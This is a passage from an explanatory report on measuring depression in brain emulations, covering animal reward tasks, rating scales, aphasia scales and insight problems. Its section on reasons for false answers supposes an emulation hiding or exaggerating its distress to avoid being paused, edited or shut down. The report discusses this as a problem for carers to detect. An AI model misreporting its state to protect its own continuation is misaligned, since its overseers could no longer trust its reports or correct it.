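In the first rat version, a rat heard a short or long tone and pressed one of two levers. Correct answers to one tone brought food three times as often as correct answers to the other. After about 40 training sessions, rats developed a bias much as people do.

In *Empirical validation of a touchscreen probabilistic reward task in rats*, Kangas, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) replaced the tones with lines on a screen and the food pellets with sweetened condensed milk. Training took about 15 sessions. Both scores responded to what they are supposed to measure. Bias grew with the difference in how often the two answers were rewarded, and averaged close to zero when they were rewarded equally. Discriminability fell when the lines were more alike.

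The other versions closely resemble this one. Hisey, Fritsch and colleagues (2023) adapted it for mice in *Early life stress in male mice blunts responsiveness*, and Wooldridge, Bergman and colleagues (2020) adapted it for four marmosets in *Translational Assessments of Reward Responsiveness in the Marmoset*.

| Subjects | Stimuli | Training | Lowered the bias | Raised the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
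| People | Mouths of 11.5 and 13 mm | Instructions and a short practice | Depression in some studies; pramipexole | No drug in these studies |
| Rats | Short and long tones | About 40 sessions | Attacks by other rats; pramipexole | Amphetamine |
| Rats | Lines of 10.5 and 31.5 cm | About 15 sessions | Not tested | Amphetamine, scopolamine |
| Mice | Lines of 12 and 24 cm | Days to weeks | Attacks when young | Not tested |
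| Marmosets | Lines of 10.5 and 31.5 cm | About 26 sessions | Not tested | Ketamine |

The mouse study is the clearest test of stress. For ten days, Hisey and colleagues put each four-week-old male mouse into the cage of an aggressive adult for up to five minutes, with a different aggressor each day. As adults, the nine mice exposed to aggressors had a much weaker bias than eight that had not been exposed (*p* = 0.009). Their discriminability did not differ significantly, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

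The same kind of stress had no effect on the mice's preference for sugar water, but the stressed animals were slower to favour the better-rewarded answer. An emulation might likewise enjoy its favourite music and still have a blunted bias.

Several drug results fit the idea that the bias tracks something relevant to depression. Scopolamine, which can act as a fast antidepressant in people, raised the bias in rats. Oxycodone, an opioid that produces euphoria but has no known antidepressant effect, did not. In the marmosets, the middle of three doses of ketamine raised the bias in all four animals. Phencyclidine, which acts on the same receptor but is not known to relieve depression, did not raise it. The drug experiments with lines used only eight rats and four marmosets.

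The formulas are the same across species, but the perceptual problem differs. In the human version, the longer mouth is only 13% longer than the shorter one and appears for a tenth of a second, whereas the long line in the rat and marmoset versions was three times the length of the short one.

People also answer rich stimuli faster than lean ones, as the head-start explanation predicts, but the marmosets took equally long over both. They may have reached the same score through a different process. An emulation of a human brain should show the human pattern, with a larger bias on its fast answers. If its bias were normal in size but lacked that pattern, carers would have some reason to doubt that the score means what it does in people.

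As with the tone tests, an emulation that could not follow instructions might learn the task from rewards alone, starting with an obvious difference between the stimuli.

### How a badly built emulation could lose the bias

Dopamine cells fire in brief bursts when a reward is better than expected, and the size of the burst roughly follows the prediction error in the equations above. Huys and colleagues point out that if each burst released less dopamine, or if the receiving cells were less sensitive to it, this would have the same effect as a lower learning rate.

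An experiment with the drug pramipexole provides some evidence. High doses imitate dopamine, but researchers believe a single low dose reduces the dopamine bursts by acting on receptors that dopamine cells use to limit their own output. Healthy volunteers who took a low dose two hours before the task developed less bias. Huys and colleagues found that a lower learning rate explained this better than lower reward sensitivity, but they caution that the conclusion rests on one experiment, which had 24 participants.

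A low dose also reduced the bias in rats, but it made them worse at telling the tones apart, so part of the effect may have been unrelated to reward. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine and related transmitters, increased the bias in rats without that side effect.

Emulation builders are likely to get these signals wrong because current brain models largely leave out neuromodulation. If the simulated bursts were too weak, the emulation's bias should grow slowly but eventually approach the normal level. If there were no bursts, or if the connections between its neurons could not change during the session, it might never develop a bias. The table lists the probable effects of several faults, all inferred from the models and from experiments on people and animals.

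| Fault | Likely result | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine bursts too weak | Bias grows slowly | Run a much longer session |
| No dopamine bursts, or no learning during the session | No bias, however long the session | Test whether it can learn which of two obvious buttons pays |
| Reward signal arrives too faintly | Bias levels off too low | Try a different kind of reward |
| Learned values barely influence action | Little or no head start on fast answers | Ask it, or test separately, which answer pays more |
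| Blurred vision | Discriminability near zero | Make the mouths easier to tell apart |
| One key favoured by a motor fault | Large bias that stays with the key | Switch which answer is rich |

The third and fourth faults are the most troublesome because they would look like depression. A faint reward signal would look like low reward sensitivity, which Huys and colleagues link to anhedonia. Cheng and colleagues found a weak link from learned values to action in depressed young people. The task could not show whether such a pattern came from a construction error or from a faithful copy of a depressed brain.

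The cause may not matter for identifying anhedonia in the sense used here, because an emulation with faulty dopamine signals really would respond less to rewards. But that reduced response would be poor evidence of low mood, since a single pill can blunt the bias within two hours.

Restoring the simulated dopamine might not improve mood either, even if it restored the bias. There is a hint that the task could predict who benefits from bupropion, an antidepressant that raises dopamine and noradrenaline. Among 26 patients in Dillon and colleagues' study who had not improved on a placebo, the 12 who later improved on bupropion had begun with a larger head start towards the rich answer than the 14 who did not. The groups were very small, and the ordinary bias score did not differ between them.

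### Detecting a change in one emulation

Split-half reliability within a session depends on how researchers split the trials. Cheng and colleagues compared the first block with the second and found a reliability of 0.61 for the bias and 0.81 for discriminability. Dillon and colleagues compared odd trials with even ones and found about 0.85 for the bias. The bias is still growing between the first block and the second, while odd and even trials cover the same period of learning. Dillon and colleagues also used 300 trials instead of 200.

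Agreement between sessions matters more to a carer. In the 2005 study, the growth in bias had a test-retest reliability of 0.57 in 25 students. Dillon and colleagues found a reliability of 0.59 for the average bias in sessions about three weeks apart. All their participants took either a placebo or bupropion between sessions, which may have lowered the figure.

With a reliability of 0.59, the smallest reliable change between two single sessions is about 1.8 standard deviations. If the standard deviation in Cheng and colleagues' sample applied, that would be a change of 0.34 in bias. If the original person had a bias of 0.19 and the emulation had none, the drop would not count as reliable. The emulation's score would have to fall to −0.15, a clear preference for the less rewarded answer.

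Four sessions each from the original person and the emulation would halve the threshold to 0.17. A fall in bias from 0.19 to 0.01, the difference between the first two subjects in the earlier table, would then just exceed it. If the original person had an average bias of 0.07, even a complete loss would still be too small to detect.

Repeated testing can be a problem because subjects may remember which answer earned more rewards. In Dillon and colleagues' second session, people already had a bias in the first block, and it did not grow. An emulation that remembered the original person's baseline sessions might start with a bias that did not come from its present response to reward. Using new pictures for each session would reduce this carry-over, if testers made them equally difficult.

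Carers could also use a precaution from the rodent studies. Kangas and colleagues first rewarded both answers equally to find out which one each rat already favoured. They then made that answer the lean one, so any preference for the rich answer had to overcome the rat's initial preference. The original person and the emulation would both need the same procedure, because it lowers the starting score.

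The task is also tedious. Dillon and colleagues gave it to people who had just had a brain scan, and discarded 10 of 59 datasets from the first session and 13 of 57 from the second, often because too many responses were implausibly fast or slow. They suspect fatigue. An emulation that can tire should do this task early in a day of testing, and carers should repeat a poor session before interpreting its score.

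## Depression rating scales for an emulation that can answer

An emulation that can understand and answer questions could take the depression scales that doctors use with patients. These scales separate depressed people from healthy ones much better than the behavioural tasks do, partly because doctors diagnose depression by asking similar questions. But the scales are meant for people who eat, sleep and have lived through the past two weeks, and an emulation may have done none of these.

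### Five common scales

| Scale | Who fills it in | Items | Range | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Clinician | 17 | 0–52 | Past week |
| Montgomery-Åsberg | Clinician | 10 | 0–60 | Past week |
| PHQ-9 | Subject | 9 | 0–27 | Past two weeks |
| Beck inventory (BDI-II) | Subject | 21 | 0–63 | Past two weeks |
| Snaith-Hamilton (pleasure) | Subject | 14 | 0–14 or 14–56 | Last few days |

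Clinicians fill in the Hamilton scale after an interview of 20 to 30 minutes. According to *Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (HDRS)* (2011), a patient gets 1 point for depressed mood if they report it only when asked, 2 if they mention it unprompted, 3 if it shows in their face, posture or voice, and 4 if they communicate almost nothing else. A total of 0 to 7 is normal, and drug trials usually admit only patients who score at least 20. Hamilton developed the scale for hospital inpatients, so it emphasizes physical symptoms.

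The Montgomery and Asberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) has separate items for the sadness a patient reports and the sadness a clinician can see. If an emulation looked miserable but claimed to be fine, the gap between the two scores could be informative, or it could mean that the software animating its face was poor.

On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The symptoms are loss of interest or pleasure, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, changed appetite, feelings of failure, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Total scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The Beck inventory gives more weight to thoughts such as self-criticism. For each item, people pick the statement that fits them from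 four options scored 0 to 3.

The Snaith-Hamilton scale measures only anhedonia. People rate how much they agree with 14 statements, such as "I would be able to enjoy my favorite meal". *Assessment of Anhedonia in Adults With and Without Mental Illness* (Trøstheim, Eikemo and colleagues, 2020) combined 168 studies with 16,494 participants. On average, healthy people disagreed with one statement and depressed people with six. The difference between the groups was 2.2 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen depressed person would report less pleasure than a randomly chosen healthy one about 94% of the time. People who had recovered from depression scored almost the same as healthy people.

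That difference is about ten times the one the largest recent study found with the probabilistic reward task. The comparison overstates the questionnaire's advantage, because loss of pleasure is itself part of the diagnosis of depression.

### How well the scores match a diagnosis

The best evidence on the PHQ-9 comes from Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*. They pooled individual data from 100 studies, in which 44,503 people had both filled in the questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview. About 10% of them had major depression. The accuracy of the usual cut-off, a score of 10 or more, depended on the kind of interview:

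| Interview | Depressed people who scored 10 or more | Other people who scored below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured, for trained clinicians | 85% | 85% |
| Fully structured, for lay interviewers | 64% | 88% |
| MINI, a brief structured interview | 74% | 89% |

Even with the most favourable figures, most positive results are false alarms when depression is uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 people were depressed, 85 depressed people and 135 others would score 10 or more, so only 39% of those flagged would be depressed. Nobody knows how common depression would be among early emulations.

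The Beck inventory is similarly accurate. *Optimal cut-offs of depression screening tools during the COVID-19 pandemic* cites a meta-analysis in which the best cut-off was 14.5. That cut-off correctly identified 86% of people with depression and 78% of people without it.

These comparisons do not test whether people describe their feelings correctly, because a diagnostic interview also relies largely on the person's own account. Someone who hides their misery on the questionnaire may also hide it from the interviewer. Fried, Flake and Robinaugh, in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, argue more generally that there is limited evidence that depression measures are valid and reliable, which casts doubt on their use for diagnosis and for tracking treatment.

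For following one emulation over time, the questionnaires still look better than the tasks. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* gives the PHQ-9 a test-retest reliability of 0.84. People without depression score 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, according to *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. With these figures, the earlier formula gives a smallest reliable change of about 4.4 points. People with depression average 13, so a typical fall into depression would raise the score by 9 points, about twice the smallest reliable change. In the ambiguous-cue test, the smallest reliable change was three times the difference between the groups.

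### Disagreements between scales

Two depression scales can both be accurate on average and still measure different things. Fried's *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017) compared seven common scales and found 52 distinct symptoms among them. Only 12% appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in just one. Fried measured the overlap between two scales by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the total number of distinct symptoms across both. The average was 0.36, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical content.

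Scores on different depression scales agree only moderately. *Agreement and Divergence Between Clinician-Rated and Self-Report Measures of Depression Symptom Severity* (Rubene-Kesele, Dechantsreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared four scales in 108 patients with major depression. The two clinician-rated scales correlated with each other at 0.59, and the two self-report questionnaires at 0.66. Correlations between a clinician-rated scale and a questionnaire ranged from 0.38 to 0.55.

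Those figures are probably low because everyone in the study was depressed, which narrowed the range of scores. Jiang and Ahmed (2009), in *An analysis of correlations among four outcome scales employed in clinical trials*, found that clinician-rated scales agreed more closely as treatment went on and some patients recovered while others did not. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee that two scales classify people alike. In *The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 vs. the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, total scores correlated at 0.72, but agreement on how severe each person's depression was came to only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

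Carers should use the same scale for the emulation as for the original person. If the person took only the Beck Depression Inventory, carers could not reliably tell from the emulation's PHQ-9 score whether its mood had changed.

### What patients report and what clinicians see

Self-reports and clinicians' ratings often share only about 25% of their variance at the start of treatment, according to *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression*. Older depressed people tend to report milder symptoms than observers see, and clinicians commonly find that people with long-standing depression are slow to notice their own improvement. An emulation of an elderly person might inherit the tendency to under-report symptoms, so a modest score could understate its depression.

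Clinicians have biases too. Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, analysed 91 trials that used both self-reports and clinician ratings. Psychotherapy appeared to work slightly better on clinicians' ratings (an effect of 0.87) than on patients' own (0.75). The gap was 0.10 when clinicians did not know who had received the therapy, and 0.20 when they knew or the trial did not report whether they knew. The 0.20 estimate was uncertain, but it fits the worry that raters see the improvement they hope for. So an engineer who has just adjusted an emulation's simulated serotonin should not also rate its mood.

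A clinician can ask what an answer meant, notice slow speech and point out contradictions. A questionnaire records feelings that may not show, without a clinician interpreting them. A clinician's impressions of an emulation would be less trustworthy than usual, because its face, voice and posture would depend on software outside the brain model. Clinicians would also rely on the emulation's answers for items such as guilt and suicidal thoughts, so their ratings would not be independent of its self-reports.

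### Questions about a body

Four of the nine PHQ-9 items concern sleep, tiredness, appetite and movement. Suppose an emulation's operators have not simulated sleep, so it never sleeps and feels tired every day. It has no appetite because it has no stomach, and it moves slowly because its virtual body is clumsy. It could truthfully answer "nearly every day" to all four items and score 12, above the cut-off of 10, without being sad.

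The clinician-rated scales have the same problem. The Hamilton items on sleep, appetite, energy, sex drive and weight can total 14 points, twice the top of the normal range. On the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, sleep and appetite can add 12 points. Clinicians are supposed to rate these two items against the person's normal pattern when well, but an emulation's only normal pattern is that of the original person, who had a body.

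The PHQ-9 asks people to count only symptoms that have bothered them, so in principle an emulation should score 0 for sleeplessness that it did not mind. But many people do not read the question that way. In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that they overslept nearly every day and were comfortable with it. The correct answer to the item on sleeping too much was "not at all", but only 55% of a general sample and 16% of a depressed sample chose it, while 40% and 75% respectively chose the maximum score of 3. An emulation would probably read the question as the original person did, so it might score 3 for sleeplessness even if it did not mind.

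Carers could drop the four bodily items, but the published cut-off would then no longer apply. The table shows three invented subjects.

| Subject | Mood and interest | Failure, concentration, death | Bodily items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented emulation without sleep or meals | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Depressed human | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Equally depressed emulation, bodily items dropped | 4 | 2 | – | 6 |

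With a cut-off of 10, carers would flag the contented emulation and miss the depressed one. Lowering the cut-off in proportion to the five remaining items would give 5.6, which the depressed emulation would just exceed. But this assumes that bodily items behave like the others, and Panayiotou and colleagues note that they form a separate cluster in some samples, so a shortened scale needs its own evidence. *Does Evidence Support the American Heart Association's Recommendation to Screen Patients* reports one study of heart patients in which the best cut-off for the part of the Beck inventory that covers thoughts was only 3 or 4. A cut-off of 4 identified 82% of depressed patients, with a confidence interval from 59% to 94%.

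Carers could not work out a new cut-off from a handful of emulations. Even with a median of 28 depressed people per study, the best PHQ-9 cut-off ranged from 3 to 18 across the studies that Negeri and colleagues pooled.

#### Scoring only mood and interest

The first two items of the PHQ-9 form a separate scale, the PHQ-2. It suits a test for low mood, which is narrower than clinical depression, but it gives more false alarms than the full questionnaire. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination With the PHQ-9* (2020) found that giving the full questionnaire only to people who scored 2 or more on the PHQ-2 would spare 57% of participants from completing it. The other 43% scored 2 or more, although only about a tenth of people in such studies are depressed.

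This two-step method would protect the contented emulation in the table from a falsely high score, because that emulation would score 0 on the first step and go no further. But an emulation that had felt a little low and a little bored on several days would score 2, go on to the full questionnaire and get 12 more points for lacking a body.

A stricter rule counts someone as depressed only if they have at least five of the nine symptoms on more than half the days, including low mood or loss of interest. This rule fails in the same way, because an emulation with all four bodily symptoms would need only either of those two to meet it.

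Even answers to the interest item depend partly on circumstances. In *Cognitive interviewing to assess and adapt three measures of mental health symptoms*, some people living with HIV in Uganda took the item to be about how physical illness affected their work. An emulation might report little interest in doing things because its operators had given it nothing to do.

#### Scales for people whose bodies mislead

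Doctors have faced a similar problem with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses people. On ordinary scales, paralysis can look like depression, so researchers wrote the ALS Depression Inventory, whose 12 items don't mention movement. *A systematic review of neuropsychiatric and cognitive assessments used in clinical trials* reports that the inventory identified every patient with major depression and ruled it out in 82% of the others. *Depressive symptoms in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* treats totals above 28 out of 48 as clinically relevant. The inventory is a good model for testing an emulation with a crude virtual body, but it still covers energy, and its thresholds come from people who eat and sleep.

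On the shorter Maudsley visual scale, people mark how they feel on three lines, for mood, pleasure and suicidal thoughts. *Longitudinal validation of the Maudsley 3-item visual analogue scale (M3VAS)* found that the scale's total score correlated at 0.91 with the PHQ-9 at the first session. The sample included both healthy people and patients, which raises the correlation.

The pleasure scale also has bodily items. An emulation that could not taste or smell might disagree with three statements about food, drink and pleasant sensations, and the original cut-off counts disagreement with more than two as anhedonia. Looking at which items it disagreed with would help distinguish this sensory loss from depression. Trøstheim and colleagues found that depressed people scored worse on every item, so an emulation that had lost only its enjoyment of meals and scents, and still looked forward to seeing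 friends, would not fit the pattern for depression.

#### Comparing each item with the original person

Carers could also compare the emulation's answers with the original person's, one item at a time. If the emulation could not sleep, a rise in the sleep score from 1 to 3 would need no further explanation, but a rise in the low-mood score from 0 to 2 would. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* makes a general case for analysing symptoms separately, since people with the same total can have different problems. Single items are noisier than totals, so carers should average several weeks of answers from both the person and the emulation.

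The bodily items are still worth asking. Someone who loved cooking may be miserable about never eating again, and that distress would be real even though it came from lacking a body. After each bodily item, carers could ask whether the emulation minds. They should leave those answers out of the total and judge low mood from the mood and interest items.

### What counts as the past two weeks

On an emulation's first day, its memories of the past two weeks would be the original person's. If that person was dying, the emulation might truthfully report two weeks of pain and despair from before the emulation existed. Restoring an old copy would cause the same confusion, because it would describe the two weeks before it was saved.

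Pauses also distort the answers. In *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression*, researchers in South Africa defined "several days" as 1 to 7 days out of 14, "more than half the days" as 8 to 11 and "nearly every day" as 12 to 14. Suppose an emulation ran for only six of the past 14 days and was miserable on all six. It would score 1 for low mood if it counted calendar days, but 3 if it counted only the days it experienced. The higher score describes its life better, so carers should count experienced time and, if possible, wait until the emulation has experienced two weeks.

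At ten times human speed, those two weeks would pass in about 34 hours. At a tenth of human speed they would take 140 days, which is a long time to leave a possibly unhappy emulation untested. Carers also need to decide what counts as a day, because a person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 224 hours in two weeks, and an emulation that never slept would reach that total in just over nine days of its own time.

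A clinician could make similar mistakes. On the Hamilton scale, a patient who spends less than three hours a day on work or hobbies gets 3 points. If operators ran an emulation for only two hours a day, it would get those 3 points even if it used the time eagerly.

One alternative is to ask the emulation several times a day how it feels at that moment, and average the answers. These questions don't refer to a period of calendar time, and they demand little memory. The published cut-offs would not apply, so carers would need to compare the average with answers that the original person had given in the same way.

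### Reasons to give a false answer

People understate their symptoms even when little depends on their answers. In *Cognitive testing of the PHQ-9 for depression screening*, several pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya were reluctant to admit to loss of interest, tiredness or feelings of failure, because doing so would mean they had failed in their duties as wives and mothers. A few churchgoers would not report low mood or thoughts of death, even if they had them.

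An emulation could have far more at stake in its answers, because the people reading them might be able to pause it, alter its brain or switch it off. If it wanted to keep running, it might hide its distress for fear that they would judge its life not worth continuing. It might also claim to be happy out of gratitude to its makers, or exaggerate its misery to get more visitors. If it wanted to die, it might admit this in the hope of being switched off, or deny it for fear of having the wish edited away. Carers could not correct for this by adding a few points to every score, because they would not know whether the emulation was overstating or understating its distress.

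Carers could weaken these motives by promising beforehand that no score would decide whether the emulation kept running. They should not promise that its answers would have no consequences, since the point of asking is to help. The interviewer should be someone who did not build the emulation and has no power over it, which would also guard against the builders' wish to see a happy result. But the emulation might be unable to check these promises, and it might know that its operators could read everything it wrote.

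Carers could also look for misreporting by asking the emulation to fill in one questionnaire for its operators and another for an outside advocate who had agreed to keep the answers private. If it regularly reported worse moods to the advocate, it would be understating its distress to the operators. The advocate would then have to decide whether to tell them, so the emulation should know from the start when the advocate would do so. If the two sets of answers matched, the emulation might be answering honestly both times, or it might distrust both readers.

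## When language or insight is impaired

Even an emulation with no reason to lie can give wrong answers if its language or insight is damaged.

Aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury, can leave people unable to say how they feel even when they know exactly. People with anosognosia, who are unaware of their own illness or disability, may speak fluently but describe their condition wrongly. Neurologists coined the word for patients who did not realise that a stroke had paralysed one side of their body, according to *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients*. In Anton syndrome, people whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they can see, and may describe a room while bumping into the furniture.

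An emulation with aphasia might answer questions about its mood accurately if its carers gave it pictures or a slider instead of words. Those aids would not help an emulation with anosognosia, which would be unaware of its impairment and give the same wrong answer. All the evidence comes from human patients, whose injuries may not resemble an emulation's faults.

### Scales for people with aphasia

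*A systematic review of mood and depression measures* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2022) looked for scales that suit people with severe language and cognitive problems after a brain injury. It covered 19 studies of 25 scales, with 2,914 participants, but could not recommend any self-report scale, because researchers had usually excluded the people who would struggle to complete one. In one group of 89 stroke patients, 26 could not give reliable yes-or-no answers. Only two scales had adequate support, both observer-rated, meaning that someone else fills them in based on the person's visible behaviour. That support came from a single study of 25 people with aphasia, which was severe or very severe in only five of them.

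One of the two is the Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire. Its ten-item hospital version is the University of Nottingham's *Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire Hospital Version (SADQ-H 10)* (2007). A nurse or carer reports on how many of the last seven days the patient:

- had weeping spells
- had restless, disturbed nights
- avoided eye contact
- burst into tears
- indicated aches and pains
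- got angry
- refused to take part in social activities
- sat without doing anything
- kept occupied during the day (scored in reverse)
- got restless and fidgety

Each item scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 30. *The assessment of depression in aphasic stroke patients* (1998) introduced the longer original and compared it with two standard questionnaires in 70 stroke patients living at home. Carers of 17 patients with aphasia filled it in twice, four weeks apart. Rose and colleagues give the correlation between the two occasions as 0.72, so an emulation's score would have to move by about 1.5 standard deviations to count as a reliable change.

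Lim and Chan (2026) ran the largest test of the hospital version in *Depression in Hospitalised Aphasic Stroke Patients*. They examined the records of 236 patients in Singapore, 27 of whom had a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a mood disorder. Fifteen of those 27 (56%) scored 7 or more, compared with 8 of the other 209 (4%). A score that high was therefore about 14 times as likely in a patient with a mood disorder as in one without (the likelihood ratio). It raised the probability that a patient had a mood disorder from 11% to 65%.

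A low score is less informative, since the scale missed 12 of the 27. The agreement may also be overstated, because the psychiatrist assessed patients after the screening and took its outcome into account. Cut-offs also vary between hospitals. An earlier study cited by Lim and Chan found that a cut-off of 6 worked best, but it compared the scale with a questionnaire that patients had to complete themselves.

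Shorter scales can perform very differently from place to place. On the six-item Signs of Depression Scale, Lim and Chan's cut-off correctly classified 60% of patients with a mood disorder and 95% of those without. Rose and colleagues describe a Dutch study of 53 patients with communication problems in which the figures were 74% and 40%, which is not much better than chance.

The other scale with adequate support is the Aphasic Depression Rating Scale. Strokengine's *Aphasic Depression Rating Scale (ADRS)* lists its nine items: broken sleep, mental anxiety, bodily anxiety, stomach symptoms, preoccupation with health, weight loss, apparent sadness, slowness of facial movement and tiredness. Apparent sadness counts most, for up to 6 of the 32 points. *Validation of the aphasic depression rating scale* reports a study of 80 stroke patients, 59 with aphasia. With a cut-off of 9, the scale correctly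 classified 83% of the patients whom a psychiatrist considered depressed and 71% of the others. Rose and colleagues give the cut-off as 19, which is probably a misprint. A carer who used that figure would miss many depressed patients.

This scale would be a poor choice for an emulation with a crude body. A motionless face would score 4 points, disturbed sleep 2 and difficulty eating 2, which would put the emulation one point short of the cut-off without any points for sadness.

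#### Answering without words

Some self-report scales replace words with pictures. In the Dynamic Visual Analogue Mood Scales, a person moves a slider that smoothly changes a photographed face, for example from sad to happy, and stops when the face matches their mood over the past week. They do this for seven pairs of feelings.

Barrows and Thomas, in *Assessment of mood in aphasia following stroke*, tested the sliders on 46 stroke survivors. Average slider scores correlated strongly with scores on a standard questionnaire on anxiety and depression (−0.80, negative because a high slider score means a good mood). On average across nine possible cut-offs, the sliders picked out 85% of the people whom the questionnaire classed as depressed and ruled out 77% of the others. However, participants had to be able to complete the questionnaire, so most of them did not need the sliders, and only 11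 had aphasia.

Scores from the beginning and end of the same sitting agreed closely (0.91), but this doesn't show whether scores would agree from week to week. The seven sliders mostly measured how pleasant the person's mood was, so an emulation that tired easily might need only one or two of them.

The sliders depend on reading faces, and depressed people tend to see less happiness in a mild smile. An emulation with that bias might choose a broader smile to match its own happiness, and so report a better mood than it had. Carers could avoid this problem by using the Depression Intensity Scale Circles, a row of six circles with increasing amounts of dark shading. In a study of 114 people with brain injuries that Rose and colleagues review, the circles correlated at 0.66 with the Beck inventory. Most of those patients could also complete the inventory, so this scale too has not been properly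 tested in people with severe impairments.

With a newer set of picture questions, people report how they feel at that moment, several times a day, which would suit an emulation with a poor memory. *Measuring affective symptoms of depression in aphasia* describes how people with aphasia, their care partners and speech therapists chose six feelings: determined, proud, interested, sad, angry and "like a failure". Participants understood the questions and thought three or four sessions a day manageable. The researchers have not yet shown how well the answers detect depression.

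Picture scales and observer ratings both miss cases, so the treatment trial *Communication and Low Mood (CALM)* admitted people with aphasia who scored as low in mood on either the Stroke Aphasic Depression Questionnaire, which an observer completes, or a visual scale for sadness. Carers who most feared missing an unhappy emulation could use the same rule, but it would produce more false alarms.

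### Asking both the patient and a carer

The Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia combines two interviews. Under its scoring guide, *The Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia* (2002), the interviewer first questions someone who knows the patient and gives each item a preliminary score, then interviews the patient about the same items. The rating form, *Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia* (2016), covers the past week and has 19 items, including a sad expression or voice, lack of reaction to pleasant events, irritability and hand wringing. The interviewer scores each item 0 if absent, 1 if mild or intermittent and 2 if severe, or marks it as impossible to evaluate.

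The form's rule that symptoms caused by physical disability or illness score zero would help with emulations. An emulation that never slept because nobody had simulated sleep would get no points for sleeplessness, though the interviewer would have to be sure of the cause.

Totals on the Cornell scale run from 0 to 38, and *Major Depressive Symptoms Increase 3-Year Mortality Rate in Patients with Mild Dementia* treats scores above 10 as major depressive symptoms. In the original study, *Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia* (1988), agreement between raters was fairly good (0.67), and scores correlated at 0.83 with depression severity under standard diagnostic criteria. But *Guide to using the Cornell Scale for depression in dementia* warns that nobody has validated the scale in people who score below 17 out of 30 on a common test of mental function, and a badly damaged emulation could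 easily score lower than that.

Leaving out the patient's interview may reduce accuracy. *Measures to assess commonly experienced symptoms for people with dementia* describes a version that care-home staff filled in for 112 residents without interviewing them. It identified only 33% of the residents whom a psychiatrist considered depressed, and correctly classed 86% of the others as not depressed. The researchers had also reworded the items and changed the answer options, which may have contributed to the poor result.

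People with intellectual disabilities can often report their own mood if the questions are simple enough. The Glasgow Depression Scale for people with a Learning Disability, which Cuthill and colleagues published in 2003, has 20 short questions with three possible answers, and a 16-item supplement for a carer. A cut-off of 13 correctly classified 96% of the depressed people and 90% of the others, and the carers' scores correlated at 0.93 with the participants' own. These figures probably overstate the scale's accuracy in borderline cases, because the researchers compared people known to be depressed with people known not to be. Short questions with a parallel form for carers would still be a sensible first choice for an emulation that understood simple speech but had trouble following longer sentences.

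### Fluent answers that are wrong

Up to 81% of people with Alzheimer's disease have anosognosia, or limited awareness of their own deficits, according to *Cognitive anosognosia and behavioral changes in probable Alzheimer's disease patients*. This might hide depression, and *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias* reports that in most studies, less aware patients have fewer depressive symptoms.

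This may be because people who do not know that their memory is failing have less to be sad about, or because they are sad and fail to notice. One study followed 107 people with Alzheimer's disease and found that those who were more aware at the start were more likely to develop low mood later, which fits the idea that awareness is distressing. But the same review describes patients who are unaware of their own depressive symptoms, which is called affective anosognosia. An emulation that did not realise how damaged it was might therefore be content, or miserable without knowing it, and it would give the same cheerful answers in both cases.

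Poor insight can make people look either happier or more depressed than they are. In *Lower cognitive function attenuates the convergence between self‐ratings and observer ratings*, older people's answers on a depression questionnaire agreed less with the ratings of informants and clinicians as their mental abilities declined. Some reported severe symptoms that the observers had not seen, while others reported few when the observers saw many. Agreement weakened even among people without a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. As with dishonest answers, carers would not know whether to raise or lower the score.

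The study treats the observers as correct, which is doubtful. *Concordance of self- and informant-rated depressive symptoms in nursing home residents* also found little agreement, and points out that observers can only rate what shows in behaviour. Only the patient can report feelings of guilt and worthlessness. The researchers recommend trying to get a self-report from people at every stage of dementia.

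Findings after brain injury are similar, though the evidence is more limited. Rose and colleagues describe an Australian study of 39 patients who rated themselves while an observer rated them on the same scales. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on a depression and anxiety questionnaire, 0.45 on a general health questionnaire and only 0.22 when patient and observer each marked a line to show how depressed the patient was. The study did not measure insight, so observers' mistakes may explain some of the disagreement.

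### Checking whether the answers can be trusted

Carers can check whether an emulation's answers about its mood are meaningful before relying on them. Even crude screening seems to help. In a French study that Rose and colleagues review, the researchers doubted the answers of 18% of stroke patients, and the scales tracked changes in mood better without those answers.

The check could have five steps:

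1. Agree on a signal for yes and no, such as two buttons, and make sure that the emulation can press either one when asked.
2. Ask 20 questions with known answers, ten of them yes and ten no, in random order.
3. Ask about mood in pairs with opposite wording, scattered through the session.
4. Repeat the questions later in a new order.
5. Test insight separately, by asking the emulation to judge something about itself that carers can measure.

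#### Questions with known answers

The questions should concern things in front of the emulation, such as "Is this a cup?", so that a poor memory does not spoil the test. If it guesses, each answer has a 50% chance of being right. The probability of getting 15 or more right out of 20 is then

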